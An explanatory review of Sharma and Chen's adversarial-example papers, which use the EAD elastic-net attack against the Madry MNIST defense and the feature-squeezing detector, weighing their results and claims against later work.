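# Yash Sharma and Pin-Yu Chen's attacks on the Madry defense and on feature squeezing

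## The two papers and the attack they share

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In 2017 and 2018, Yash Sharma of The Cooper Union in New York and Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research wrote two short papers attacking defenses that had done well in earlier tests against such inputs. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, released in October 2017 and presented at an ICLR workshop the following year, targets the Madry model, a classifier of handwritten digits whose makers at MIT had invited outsiders to break it. The rules of that challenge let an attacker change each pixel by at most 0.3 of its range. Sharma and Chen dropped the limit and fooled the model with images that showed little visible damage. They argued that such a limit, on its own, is a poor measure of how much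 an image has changed to the eye. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, released in March 2018, attacks feature squeezing, a method for detecting adversarial examples. Sharma and Chen got past the detector by increasing the strength of kinds of attack it had caught before, and argued that anyone proposing a defense should test it against stronger attack settings. Both papers rely on an attack called EAD ("elastic-net attacks to deep neural networks"), which Sharma and Chen had developed with three colleagues while Sharma was an intern at IBM.

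### What an attacker knows and may change

The classifiers are neural networks that take in pixel values and return a score for each possible label. MNIST, the dataset used to train the Madry model, contains 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits in ten classes. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Researchers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so a change of 1.0 turns a black MNIST pixel white.

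A targeted attack tries to make the model choose a specific wrong class, such as classifying a picture of a 4 as a 9, while a non-targeted attack accepts any wrong class. Targeted attacks are harder, and how hard depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, reported separate results for the easiest wrong class, the hardest, and one drawn at random.

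Carlini and Wagner also gave their attacker the whole network, including its architecture and weights. The main benefit of this white-box setting is that the attacker can compute the gradient, which measures how the model's output would respond to a small change in each pixel. An attacker without that access can build adversarial examples on another model for the same task and try them on the target. This transfer attack has a fair chance of working because an image that fools one model often fools others.

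Any claim that a defense works depends on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and may change. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this precise by defining a set of allowed perturbations for each image. They considered a model perfectly robust if no perturbation in the set could fool it. They let every pixel change by up to a fixed amount ε, and noted that fuller notions of visual similarity were an important subject for later research. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2018) adds a detector, so an attacker must fool the model and also evade the detector.

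The simplest attack under a per-pixel limit takes a single step. The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, computes the gradient of the model's training loss, which measures how wrong the model is, and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction makes the loss larger. I-FGSM, the iterative version, takes several smaller steps and clips the image back into the allowed range after each one. Sharma and Chen ran it with ten steps of ε/10. Projected gradient descent, PGD, repeats the same update from a random starting point inside the allowed range:

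xₖ₊₁ = clip( xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)) )

Here L is the loss, y is the correct label and α is the step size. For a targeted attack the sign flips, and the steps reduce the loss for the attacker's chosen label. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from as many as 100,000 random points around an image and found that the losses it reached clustered tightly. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack limited to the same set of perturbations would do much better.

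Since both attacks use only the sign of the gradient, each step changes every pixel by the same amount, however little that pixel affects the loss. This tends to produce a faint change over most of the image, which suits a per-pixel limit very well but is larger than necessary by almost any other measure of distortion.

### Four measures of distortion

Researchers compare perturbations by subtracting the original image from the altered one, pixel by pixel, and reducing the differences to one number. L0 distortion counts the pixels that changed. L1 adds up the sizes of the changes. L2 is their Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of their squares. L∞ is the size of the largest change.

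These can conflict sharply. For example, a 28×28 image has 784 pixels, and it could be altered by shifting every pixel by 0.3 or by shifting only 20 pixels by the full 1.0.

| Measure | All 784 pixels by 0.3 | 20 pixels by 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 784 | 20 |
| L1 | 235.2 | 20 |
| L2 | 8.4 | about 4.5 |
| L∞ | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Under an L∞ limit of 0.3, the change to all 784 pixels is allowed. The change to 20 pixels is more than three times the limit, although it is smaller by every other measure and less than a tenth the size by L1. The table doesn't show which change looks worse to a person. Carlini and Wagner said that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly, and declined to say which comes closest.

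They built attacks for L0, L2 and L∞, the three measures in common use at the time. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) added an attack for L1, which had received little attention, because keeping L1 small favours changes to few pixels. Minimizing L2 does not have the same effect. Changing one pixel by 1 gives an L1 of 1 and a squared L2 of 1. Changing a hundred pixels by 0.01 each still gives an L1 of 1, but a squared L2 of only 0.01. An attack that minimizes L2 therefore favours small changes spread over many pixels, while spreading a change out does not reduce L1. Minimizing L0, the number of changed pixels, would be the more obvious way to get sparse changes, but L0 has no useful gradient to follow.

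### How EAD works

EAD treats the making of an adversarial example as a minimization problem. Given an original image x₀ and a target class t, it looks for the image x that solves

minimize c · f(x, t) + β‖x − x₀‖₁ + ‖x − x₀‖₂², with every pixel of x between 0 and 1.

The last two terms are the L1 distortion, with weight β, and the squared L2 distortion. Statisticians call this mixture an elastic net, and have long used it to pick out relevant variables in regression. The term f measures how far the attack still is from success:

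f(x, t) = max{ (highest logit among the other classes) − (logit of t), −κ }

Logits are the raw scores that a network converts to probabilities. f is positive while some other class has a higher logit than t, and negative once t takes the lead. It keeps falling as the lead grows, until the lead reaches κ, the confidence parameter, and f stops at −κ. Beyond that point a bigger lead doesn't lower f, so the attack can only reduce the distortion terms. A non-targeted attack uses the same formula with the roles changed, so that some other class has to lead the correct class by κ.

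The constant c balances the two aims. If it is too small, the cheapest solution is to leave the image alone. If it is too large, the search goes after the target class greedily and ends up with more distortion than it needed. Carlini and Wagner, who had the same constant in their own attack, saw it rarely succeed on MNIST with c below 0.1, and always succeed, at a growing cost in distortion, with c above 1. No single value suits every image, so EAD searches. Chen and colleagues start c at 0.001 and try nine values by binary search, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. For each value they run 1,000 rounds of the following:

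1. Compute the gradient of c·f plus the squared L2 term, and move the image a small step against it. The step size starts at 0.01 and shrinks as the run goes on.
2. Compare each pixel with the original. Where the difference is β or less, restore the original value. Where it is more, pull the pixel back towards the original by β, and clip it to the range from 0 to 1.
3. Carry part of the latest movement over into the next round, as momentum, to speed up convergence.
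4. If the target class now leads by the required margin, keep the image as a candidate.

At the end, EAD returns the candidate with the least distortion. The user chooses whether to measure distortion by the elastic-net mixture or by L1 alone.

The comparison with the original in step 2, which Chen and colleagues call shrinkage-thresholding, makes the changes sparse. With β at 0.01, a pixel that the gradient step has moved from 0.500 to 0.506 returns to 0.500, and one that has moved to 0.530 ends the round at 0.520.

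EAD, as originally written, penalizes L1 distortion at least a hundred times as heavily as the β in its objective suggests. The textbook version of the algorithm multiplies the threshold by the step size, so a β of 0.01 would have little effect. EAD instead subtracts the full β in every round, while its gradient step is still multiplied by a factor of 0.01 or less. A pixel at its original value therefore changes only if the step size times the gradient exceeds β. For β = 0.01, this takes a gradient above 1, while in the textbook version a gradient just above 0.01 would be enough. Pixels with a weak influence on the outcome return to their original values each round, so their changes never accumulate.

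### What β and κ do

When β is 0, the L1 term vanishes, the thresholding only keeps pixels in range, and EAD solves the same problem as Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack (the C&W attack). Carlini and Wagner instead write each pixel as ½(tanh w + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimize over w. The two methods give nearly the same results. On MNIST, with random target classes, Chen and colleagues measured an average L2 distortion of 1.953 for EAD at β = 0 and 1.972 for the C&W attack. But the tanh method fails once the L1 term is added. Raising β from 0 to 0.01 with that method lowered the average L1 distortion only from 22.46 to 22.27, which is why EAD needs its own algorithm. Chen and colleagues considered the C&W attack the state of the art for L2, but a later method called DDN has since overtaken it. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of 102 attack implementations, ranks DDN first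 for L2 on both CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet dataset.

Raising β clearly changes EAD's results, as the averages below show for attacks on an undefended MNIST classifier. Every setting had a 100 percent success rate.

| β | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.63 | 1.953 | 0.512 |
| 0.0001 | 20.98 | 1.951 | 0.521 |
| 0.001 | 17.40 | 2.001 | 0.594 |
| 0.01 | 13.56 | 2.395 | 0.852 |

As β grows, the total change (L1) falls by 40 percent while the largest single change (L∞) climbs towards the maximum possible, because the attack changes fewer pixels by larger amounts. An L∞-based I-FGSM attack on the same classifier spread smaller changes over more pixels. Its average L∞ was 0.227, about a quarter of EAD's at β = 0.01, and its average L1 was 71.39, more than five times EAD's. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.05 hardly lowered EAD's L1 distortion on MNIST, which was then 13.38. On CIFAR-10 the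 same increase raised the L1 distortion when EAD picked its final image by L1 alone, which Chen and colleagues attributed to excessive shrinking. In the attack on feature squeezing, Sharma and Chen set β to 0.01 for MNIST and 0.001 for CIFAR-10.

The other parameter, κ, sets attack strength. With κ at 0, the search can stop as soon as the wrong class edges ahead. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, points out that any slight further disturbance may tip such an image back. A larger κ pushes the image deeper into the wrong class but distorts it more. The ratio between two classes' probabilities grows exponentially with the gap between their logits, so a lead of 10 means that the model gives the wrong class about 22,000 times the probability of the runner-up.

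Values of κ are not comparable across networks, though, because networks differ in the size of their logits. Carlini and Wagner measured the logits of a network before and after defensive distillation, a defense that trains a second network on the softened outputs of the first. The absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in the ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one, so a lead that would be enormous in the ordinary network, such as 10, is trivial in the distilled one.

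A high κ is mainly useful for attacking a model or detector that the attacker did not optimize against. Chen and colleagues built adversarial examples on an undefended MNIST network and tried them on a distilled one. Few of them worked at κ = 0. At higher κ, EAD's success rate peaked at 98.6 percent and the C&W attack's at 87.4 percent. For the hardest target classes, the rates were 87 percent for EAD and 30.5 percent for C&W. Chen and colleagues credit EAD's thresholding step for the difference, but the experiment shows only that EAD transferred better, not why. Defensive distillation was also a weak defense, since Carlini and Wagner had already broken it with white-box attacks.

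I-FGSM stayed below 2 percent in the same test. It has no κ, and Chen and colleagues had set its ε, image by image, to the smallest value that fooled the original network, so its examples had almost no margin and rarely transferred to another model. ε is I-FGSM's strength setting, and Sharma and Chen also raised it in their later work on feature squeezing. But too high an ε permits changes that anyone would notice, and too high a κ makes both EAD and the C&W attack transfer less often, because the optimizer may no longer find any image that reaches the required margin.

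## Changing the distance measure: the attack on the Madry model

Mądry and colleagues wrote their aim, robustness to every allowed perturbation, as a minimization with a maximization inside it:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image with correct label y, L for the loss, and E for the average over images. S is the set of allowed perturbations, which here change each pixel by at most 0.3. The attacker tries to maximize the loss over these perturbations, and the defender chooses weights to minimize that maximum. Adversarial training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of training images, it runs 40 steps of PGD to search for the perturbation with the highest loss, then updates the weights on the perturbed images.

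The network is small, with two convolutional layers and one large fully connected layer. With ordinary training, it classified 99.2 percent of the MNIST test images correctly, and a single FGSM step at ε = 0.3 cut that to 6.4 percent. With adversarial training, it classified 98.8 percent of unaltered images correctly, and 89.3 percent under the strongest attack Mądry and colleagues tried, PGD with 100 steps and 20 random restarts.

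They also wrote that the model kept "significant resistance" to perturbations limited by L2, which it had not trained on, and that its accuracy was quite good even at an L2 distortion of 4.5. They considered changes of that size large enough to confuse a person.

For the public challenge, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) published the training code and architecture but kept the weights secret, so entrants had to use transfer attacks. Entrants submitted altered versions of all 10,000 test images, with each pixel changed by at most 0.3. The best transfer attack lowered accuracy to 92.76 percent. The group released the weights in October 2017 and later opened a second leaderboard for white-box attacks. PGD with 50 restarts started that board at 89.62 percent, and nearly four years of white-box attacks lowered accuracy only to 88.00 percent before submissions closed in 2022. The defense held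 up well within the limit of 0.3 per pixel.

### Attacks without the 0.3 limit

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, called the limit an unrealistic constraint on the attacker and dropped it. The title of the paper's first version began with "Breaking", which they changed to "Attacking" in later versions and the one they presented at ICLR.

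Sharma and Chen kept the transfer setting. They trained three undefended networks with the same architecture as the Madry model and built adversarial examples against all three at once, because they expected an image that fools several networks to be more likely to fool another. They used 1,000 random test images and, for targeted attacks, chose a random wrong class as the target. For EAD and the C&W attack, they varied the confidence κ. For PGD and I-FGSM, which took 40 steps each, they tried every ε from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1 and reported the lowest ε that gave the highest success rate. The table shows the results, with β = 0.01 for EAD and distortions averaged over successful examples only.

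| Attack | Targeted success | L1 | L2 | Non-targeted success | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 68.5% | 188.3 | 8.9 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 |
| I-FGSM | 75.1% | 144.5 | 7.4 | 99.8% | 199.4 | 10.7 |
| C&W, κ = 50 | 92.9% | 117.5 | 8.0 | 99.1% | 78.7 | 5.6 |
| EAD, κ = 10 | 27.4% | 25.8 | 3.2 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.6 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 85.8% | 49.6 | 5.2 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.2 |
| EAD, κ = 50 | 98.5% | 93.5 | 7.7 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.8 |
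| EAD, κ = 70 | 67.2% | 148.9 | 10.4 | 99.8% | 90.8 | 7.7 |

In the targeted case, EAD is clearly the stronger attack. At κ = 30 it already beats I-FGSM, with about a third of the L1 distortion. In the non-targeted case, almost every attack succeeds if allowed enough distortion, and the attacks differ mainly in how much they need. PGD needs nearly five times the L1 distortion of EAD at κ = 50 to reach the same success rate.

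PGD's 99.9 percent is very weak evidence about the defense, though, because it comes at ε = 0.8. Mądry and colleagues had pointed out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which defeats any classifier. EAD had no limit on single pixels, and its average L∞ distortion at κ = 50 was 1.0 or just below. But greying out an image would take an L1 distortion of about 392 (784 pixels changed by 0.5 each), and EAD's non-targeted examples averaged only 57.7, so it did not get its results that way.

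EAD's targeted success fell from 98.5 percent at κ = 50 to 67.2 percent at κ = 70, an odd result that Sharma and Chen do not explain. The C&W attack's success fell further, from 92.9 to 34.8 percent. A plausible reason is that the optimizer could not satisfy such a high κ in all three networks at once. This fits the results from a single undefended network, where EAD's targeted success was still rising at κ = 70.

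Those single-network results are weaker overall. EAD's best targeted success rate was 82.7 percent, compared with 75.8 percent for the C&W attack and 41.2 percent for PGD. At κ = 10, EAD's rate was only 3.6 percent. In the non-targeted case, PGD reached 99.7 percent and EAD 94.7 percent, though PGD's changes were again several times larger by L1. Much of EAD's success in the main experiment therefore depended on using three networks, which was easy here because the challenge had made the architecture public.

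It is less clear how much of EAD's advantage comes from the L1 term. With three networks and κ = 10, raising β from 0.0001 to 0.01 lifted targeted success from 1.4 to 27.4 percent, good evidence that penalizing L1 helps when the attacker wants small changes. At κ = 50 the same increase made no real difference (98.7 and 98.5 percent), yet EAD still beat the C&W attack at every β. The two attacks also use different optimizers, which may explain part of the gap.

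### Testing the argument

Sharma and Chen argue against using L∞ as the sole measure of visual distortion. Their argument requires that the 0.3 limit is meant to represent visual similarity to the original, that some images beyond the limit still look nearly the same as the original, and that the model misclassifies those images.

Saying that the limit stands for "looks the same" could mean that every image within the limit looks like the original, or that every image that looks like the original falls within the limit. EAD produced images that fall outside the limit but, on Sharma and Chen's account, look fairly clean. These count only against the second claim, which Mądry and colleagues never made. They wrote that the set of allowed perturbations should capture perceptual similarity, but presented L∞ as a natural choice, not a complete one. Sharma and Chen also have some evidence against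 the first claim, because they found that PGD's noise was plainly visible at ε = 0.3, where the attack rarely transferred, so some images within the limit look damaged.

The claim that images beyond the limit can look nearly the same rests on a few printed pictures, which show EAD's examples beside PGD's at a similar L∞ distortion. Sharma and Chen say EAD's look much cleaner, but they asked no one else to judge. The comparison is also lopsided because of how PGD spreads its changes.

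A more serious problem is that the pictures show EAD at κ = 10, where 39.9 percent of non-targeted attacks and 27.4 percent of targeted ones succeeded. The success rates near 100 percent come from κ = 50, with at least three times the L1 distortion. MNIST digits are white on black, and the pixel values of an average image add up to only about 100, so an attacker could erase the digit with an L1 distortion of roughly 100. EAD's targeted examples at κ = 50 average 93.5. Changes of that size are unlikely to leave most digits looking nearly untouched. The premise only requires that some altered images look nearly untouched, and the κ = 10 examples may well be enough for that. But the paper does not show that an attacker can fool the model almost every time with little visible damage.

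The best-supported premise is that the model misclassifies these images, and this is also evidence against the claim about L2. At κ = 30, EAD's non-targeted attack succeeded 94.5 percent of the time with an average L2 distortion of 4.2, below the 4.5 at which Mądry and colleagues had reported quite good accuracy. Sharma and Chen did not draw attention to this result, although it conflicts more directly than any of their others with a claim by the model's makers. How far an attack from outside the threat model counts against a defense in general is a separate question.

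### Why 0.3 is a special limit on MNIST

Most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white. Binarization rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 before the image reaches the network. A black pixel that an attacker has raised to 0.3 goes back to 0, and a white pixel lowered to 0.7 goes back to 1. Only the grey pixels along the edges of a stroke, with values between 0.2 and 0.8, can round to the wrong value. Binarization therefore removes most of the changes an attacker can make under a limit of 0.3 per pixel. It can't undo a change of 1.0, which turns a black pixel white, and EAD makes many changes close to that size.

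The Madry model learned something similar on its own. When Mądry and colleagues inspected its first layer, they found that only 3 of the 32 filters were in use, and that each of those had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes

max(0, a·x − b)

for each pixel value x, with constants a and b. It outputs zero for every pixel below b/a, so a black pixel stays at zero until the attacker raises it past that threshold. The rest of the network works from three thresholded copies of the image.

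Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, tested how much robustness binarization provides without adversarial training. They put a rounding step in front of an ordinary network and ran a wide range of L∞ attacks on it, including some that need no gradients, because rounding destroys gradients. The median change needed to fool the network was 0.34 per pixel, the same as for the Madry model. At the limit of 0.3, the plain network classified 0 percent of images correctly, the binarized network 64 percent and the Madry model 88 percent. Schott and colleagues described the Madry model as performing "not much better than simple input binarization". That is fair for the median but understates the 24-point gap at the limit the model was trained for. Mądry and colleagues had also built the thresholds and other learned features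 into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled the resulting models on every test image. Binarization explains why the task was much easier than it looks, but adversarial training still improved robustness.

The model's accuracy also drops abruptly when ε rises above 0.3. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, tested several L∞ attacks on the adversarially trained network from the challenge's public code. The lowest accuracy under any of these attacks was 87.2 percent at ε = 0.3, 64.2 percent at 0.325 and 11.7 percent at 0.35.

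Sharma and Chen tried the obvious remedy of training with a larger ε, retraining the Madry model against PGD at each ε from 0.1 to 1.0. The training worked up to 0.3, where accuracy under attack was 91.14 percent. From 0.4 upwards, accuracy was 11.35 percent on both attacked and unattacked images, except at 0.7, where it was 10.28 percent. These figures match the shares of ones and sevens in the MNIST test set, so each of these networks was evidently assigning every image to a single class. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same collapse when they used PGD to train networks that were too small.

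Sharma and Chen took 0.3 to be the largest ε at which the model can be trained, and found this understandable because larger perturbations are so visible. Training was bound to fail from 0.5 upwards, where an attacker can turn any image uniformly grey. Only the failure at 0.4 is informative, and it may be due to this architecture and training recipe rather than a limit on all models. Schott and colleagues built a classifier called Binary ABS, which binarizes the image, compares it with a separately learned model of each digit and picks the digit that fits best. Their attacks needed a median L∞ distortion of 0.44 to fool it, so at 0.4 it withstood every attack they tried on more than half of the images. A better attack might lower that median, but the result makes it less likely that no model can be robust at 0.4.

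Even if training at 0.4 had succeeded, it would not have covered EAD's examples, whose largest changes are close to 1.0. An L∞ limit wide enough to include them would also let the attacker turn every image grey. Sharma and Chen instead suggested adding L1 or L2 to defenses such as adversarial training.

### How small the changes can be

Transfer attacks only roughly measure a model's vulnerability because they rely on wide margins, which increase the distortion. Once the Madry model's weights were public, researchers could search directly for the smallest change that fools it.

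For each image, Schott and colleagues took the smallest successful change that any of their attacks had found, and reported the median over all images.

| Measure | Undefended network | Madry model |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| L2 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| L0 | 9 pixels | 4 pixels |

Adversarial training made the model four times as robust by the distance measure used in training. It gained little robustness by L2, and by L0 it became less robust than an undefended network. Changing at most 12 pixels was enough to fool it on every image, while the undefended network still got 19 percent right. Binarization explains why the model wasn't protected against full-size changes to single pixels, but not why it did worse than the undefended network, and Schott and colleagues gave no reason for that.

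Their L2 figure of 1.4 is far below the median of more than 5 that Mądry and colleagues had reported. The difference comes from gradient masking, in which a model's gradients fail to guide attacks and the model looks more robust than it is. An iterative gradient attack, essentially PGD adapted to L2, needed a median distortion of 4.8 on the Madry model and 1.1 on the undefended network. The figure of 1.4 came from the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients. It starts from an image that the model misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. The thresholds in the first layer are a likely cause of the masking, since a pixel below the threshold has no effect on the output, so the gradient there is zero. Sharma and Chen had avoided the problem by taking their gradients from undefended networks.

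Schott and colleagues described the smallest L2 changes that made the Madry model misclassify a digit as clearly visible but making little sense to a person, because they did not make the digit look more like another one. This supports a more modest version of Sharma and Chen's claim about appearance, that the model misclassifies images in which a person would notice some damage but still see the right digit. As with the earlier pictures, this was the researchers' own judgement.

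Neither set of results measures L1 directly. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) did so in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, but on a different network. They used a verification program that either proves that no adversarial example exists within a given distance or returns one, and they narrowed the distance step by step. The method is so slow that they had to use a tiny network, with 24 neurons in each layer. They trained one version normally and another by Mądry and colleagues' method, then tested ten images with each of the nine wrong classes as a target. Over the 35 cases in which the search finished for both versions, Mądry and colleagues' method raised the average L∞ distance from 0.039 to 0.165. For L1, the average rose only from 7.49 to 8.13. But 84 of the 90 L1 searches on the undefended version ran out of time, so the true distances may be smaller, and Carlini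 and colleagues left L1 out of their assessment of the defense. Their result is good evidence that the training method improves L∞ robustness on a small network, but weak evidence about L1.

Croce and Hein measured L1 distortion on two networks from the challenge's code, one trained normally and one adversarially. Their attack, FAB, treats the boundary between two classes as locally flat, moves the image onto it, and keeps pulling the result back towards the original. It uses the gradient's direction but not its size, which makes it less vulnerable to gradient masking. The table gives the average L1 distortion of the successful examples from FAB and from EAD, which Croce and Hein ran with settings meant to minimize L1.

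| Attack | Undefended network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| EAD | 6.38 | 8.26 |
| FAB | 6.04 | 3.36 |

Measured by FAB, adversarial training nearly halved the L1 change needed to fool the network. With an L1 limit of 5, equivalent to turning five black pixels white, the adversarially trained network kept 76.0 percent accuracy against EAD but 17.6 percent against FAB with 100 restarts. FAB also found an average L2 distance of 1.12, against 1.00 for the undefended network, so the small L2 advantage that Schott and colleagues had measured almost disappeared. Sharma and Chen were right that the model was weak against sparse changes, and it was weaker than their attack showed. Someone who tested it only with EAD, even with full access to the weights, would have concluded that adversarial training had made it more robust by L1.

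## Raising attack strength: the attack on feature squeezing

Feature squeezing adds a check on each incoming image without changing the classifier. Xu and colleagues reasoned that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, which gives attackers more freedom to alter them. A digit, for example, is as readable in black and white as in 256 shades of grey. Their detector simplifies the image, runs the classifier on both versions, and compares the predictions. Simplifying a legitimate image should barely change the prediction, so if the prediction changes a lot, the image is probably adversarial.

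Xu and colleagues call each way of simplifying an image a squeezer, and their joint detector combines several:

- **Bit-depth reduction** rounds each pixel to one of a few evenly spaced levels. The MNIST detector uses one bit, which is binarization. The CIFAR-10 detector uses five bits, or 32 levels per colour channel.
- **Median smoothing** replaces each pixel with the median of a 2×2 window. A lone white pixel on a black background disappears. When a window holds two black and two white pixels, the filter takes the larger value, so a pair of neighbouring white pixels still leaves a mark.
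- **Non-local means** searches a 13×13 area for 3×3 patches that resemble each other and averages them. Only the CIFAR-10 detector uses it, because MNIST images have few similar patches.

The detector then computes

score = max over squeezers of ‖g(x) − g(squeeze(x))‖₁

where g(x) is the list of probabilities that the classifier gives to the ten classes. The score runs from 0, for identical predictions, to 2, for two certain predictions of different classes. Xu and colleagues set the threshold from legitimate images alone, at a value that no more than 5 percent of them exceed. This gave 0.0029 for MNIST and 1.1402 for CIFAR-10. The thresholds are so far apart because smoothing hardly affects predictions for digits but often changes predictions for small colour photographs.

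The joint detector caught 98.2 percent of successful adversarial examples from ten attack configurations on MNIST, and 84.5 percent from eleven on CIFAR-10. It caught every example from the C&W attack on both datasets. It did worst on the two simplest attacks, catching 55 percent of I-FGSM's examples and 20.8 percent of FGSM's on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues suspected that these attacks make larger changes than squeezing can undo. That may be true of FGSM, but I-FGSM's changes were smaller, by both L2 and L∞, than those of Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack, and the detector caught at least 98 percent of that attack's examples.

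The detection tests covered one strength per attack. According to Sharma and Chen, κ was 10 for the C&W attack, and ε for I-FGSM was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.008 on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues also picked their combination of squeezers by how well it detected these same attacks, so the detection rates are weak evidence about other settings.

### Why a wider margin gets through

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) had already noted in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* that simple filters work so well against Carlini and Wagner's attacks partly because those attacks change an image as little as possible.

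Raising κ makes the attack push the wrong class further ahead, which takes a larger change to the image. Squeezing can then undo part of that change and still leave the wrong class with nearly all the probability. The classifier makes the same mistake on the squeezed and unsqueezed images, and the detector can't catch it because it only compares the two predictions with each other.

The invented predictions below are for a picture of a 4 that an attacker has altered to pass as a 9. All other digits have a probability of zero.

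| | Before squeezing | After squeezing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin | 9: 0.9999, 4: 0.0001 | 9: 0.3000, 4: 0.7000 | 1.3998 |
| Wide margin | 9: 1.0000, 4: 0.0000 | 9: 0.9990, 4: 0.0010 | 0.0020 |

With the real MNIST threshold of 0.0029, the detector flags the first image and accepts the second as a 9. The threshold is strict. If squeezing had lowered the wide-margin image's probability to 0.99, its score would have been 0.02 and the detector would have flagged it, even though the predicted label would still have been 9.

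An image that starts with a near-certain wrong prediction passes only if the wrong class keeps a probability of at least about 0.9985 after squeezing. Against a single rival class, that is a lead of about 6.5 logits, so an attack at κ = 10 can lose only about 3.5 logits to squeezing, while an attack at κ = 40 can lose more than 33. The CIFAR-10 threshold is far looser and requires a probability of only about 0.43, so an image can pass even if the classifier gives the correct label a slightly higher probability after squeezing.

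### The experiment

Sharma and Chen took 100 random images from each test set and used the same classifiers and thresholds as Xu and colleagues. They released the paper as a preprint, and the computer science bibliography dblp lists no other version.

Sharma and Chen optimized their attacks against the classifier alone and then checked which images passed the detector. Xu and colleagues call this kind of attacker "oblivious" and measured their main detection rates in the same setting. So this attack, unlike the one on the Madry model, stayed within the defense's threat model. Sharma and Chen had one advantage over a truly oblivious attacker, which was that they could see which attack strengths worked.

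For targeted attacks, they tried two wrong classes per image: the next one in order (a 5 for a picture of a 4) and the one to which the classifier gave the lowest probability. The first table gives the success rates on MNIST and the distortions for the non-targeted attack.

| MNIST | Non-targeted | Next class | Least likely | L1 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, κ = 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 21.1 | 0.568 |
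| C&W, κ = 20 | 15% | 10% | 24% | 27.2 | 0.665 |
| C&W, κ = 30 | 64% | 67% | 91% | 34.3 | 0.754 |
| C&W, κ = 40 | 87% | 97% | 100% | 42.0 | 0.831 |
| EAD, κ = 10 | 24% | 7% | 7% | 11.4 | 0.879 |
| EAD, κ = 20 | 80% | 65% | 78% | 15.3 | 0.921 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 95% | 97% | 93% | 20.2 | 0.957 |
| EAD, κ = 40 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 26.5 | 0.972 |
| I-FGSM | 100% | 78% | 67% | 196.0 | 0.900 |

On CIFAR-10, κ had to go higher.

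| CIFAR-10 | Non-targeted | Next class | Least likely | L1 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, κ = 10 | 32% | 0% | 0% | 10.5 | 0.033 |
| C&W, κ = 30 | 78% | 51% | 6% | 28.8 | 0.073 |
| C&W, κ = 50 | 96% | 98% | 94% | 59.3 | 0.130 |
| C&W, κ = 70 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 120.2 | 0.243 |
| EAD, κ = 10 | 46% | 10% | 0% | 6.4 | 0.079 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 78% | 51% | 23% | 18.9 | 0.146 |
| EAD, κ = 50 | 94% | 96% | 90% | 42.4 | 0.206 |
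| EAD, κ = 70 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83.1 | 0.317 |
| I-FGSM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81.2 | 0.070 |

Sharma and Chen describe the distortions as averages over successful examples. But they report a distortion for the C&W attack at κ = 10 on MNIST, which has a success rate of zero, so the averages must include images that fooled the classifier but not the detector.

At κ = 10, none of the targeted C&W examples passed on either dataset, which agrees with the results of Xu and colleagues. Raising κ reversed the outcome. With 100 images, a measured rate of 97 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 91 to 99 percent, so gaps of a few points between attacks mean little. But sampling error can't explain a rise from 24 to 80 percent or from 0 to 87 percent.

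Sharma and Chen write that EAD outperforms the C&W attack "in all cases", but their CIFAR-10 results contradict this. At κ = 50, C&W's success rate is two points higher in the non-targeted and next-class tests and four points higher in the least-likely test. These leads amount to two to four images, so the two attacks are best regarded as tied there. EAD's advantage is clearer on MNIST, where at κ = 30 it had a higher non-targeted success rate than C&W at κ = 40, with less than half the L1 distortion and slightly less L2 distortion.

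The claim of "minimal visual distortion" again rests on printed pictures that nobody outside the project judged. It is better supported than the similar claim about the Madry model, because these pictures come from settings where the attack usually works. Sharma and Chen chose them at random and printed EAD's examples up to κ = 30 on MNIST and κ = 50 on CIFAR-10, where its non-targeted success rates were 95 and 94 percent. The average L1 distortion on MNIST, 20.2, is only about a fifth of the summed pixel values of a typical digit. Sharma and Chen acknowledge that the damage is more apparent in the targeted examples. The perfect scores on CIFAR-10 come from κ = 70, which needs about twice the L1 distortion of κ = 50, and they printed no pictures from that setting.

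I-FGSM's perfect non-targeted score on MNIST means very little, because it took changes of about 0.9 per pixel, more than enough to grey out any image. Sharma and Chen concede that the images are clearly distorted. On CIFAR-10, I-FGSM needed changes of only 0.07 for the non-targeted attack, but about 0.3 for the targeted ones.

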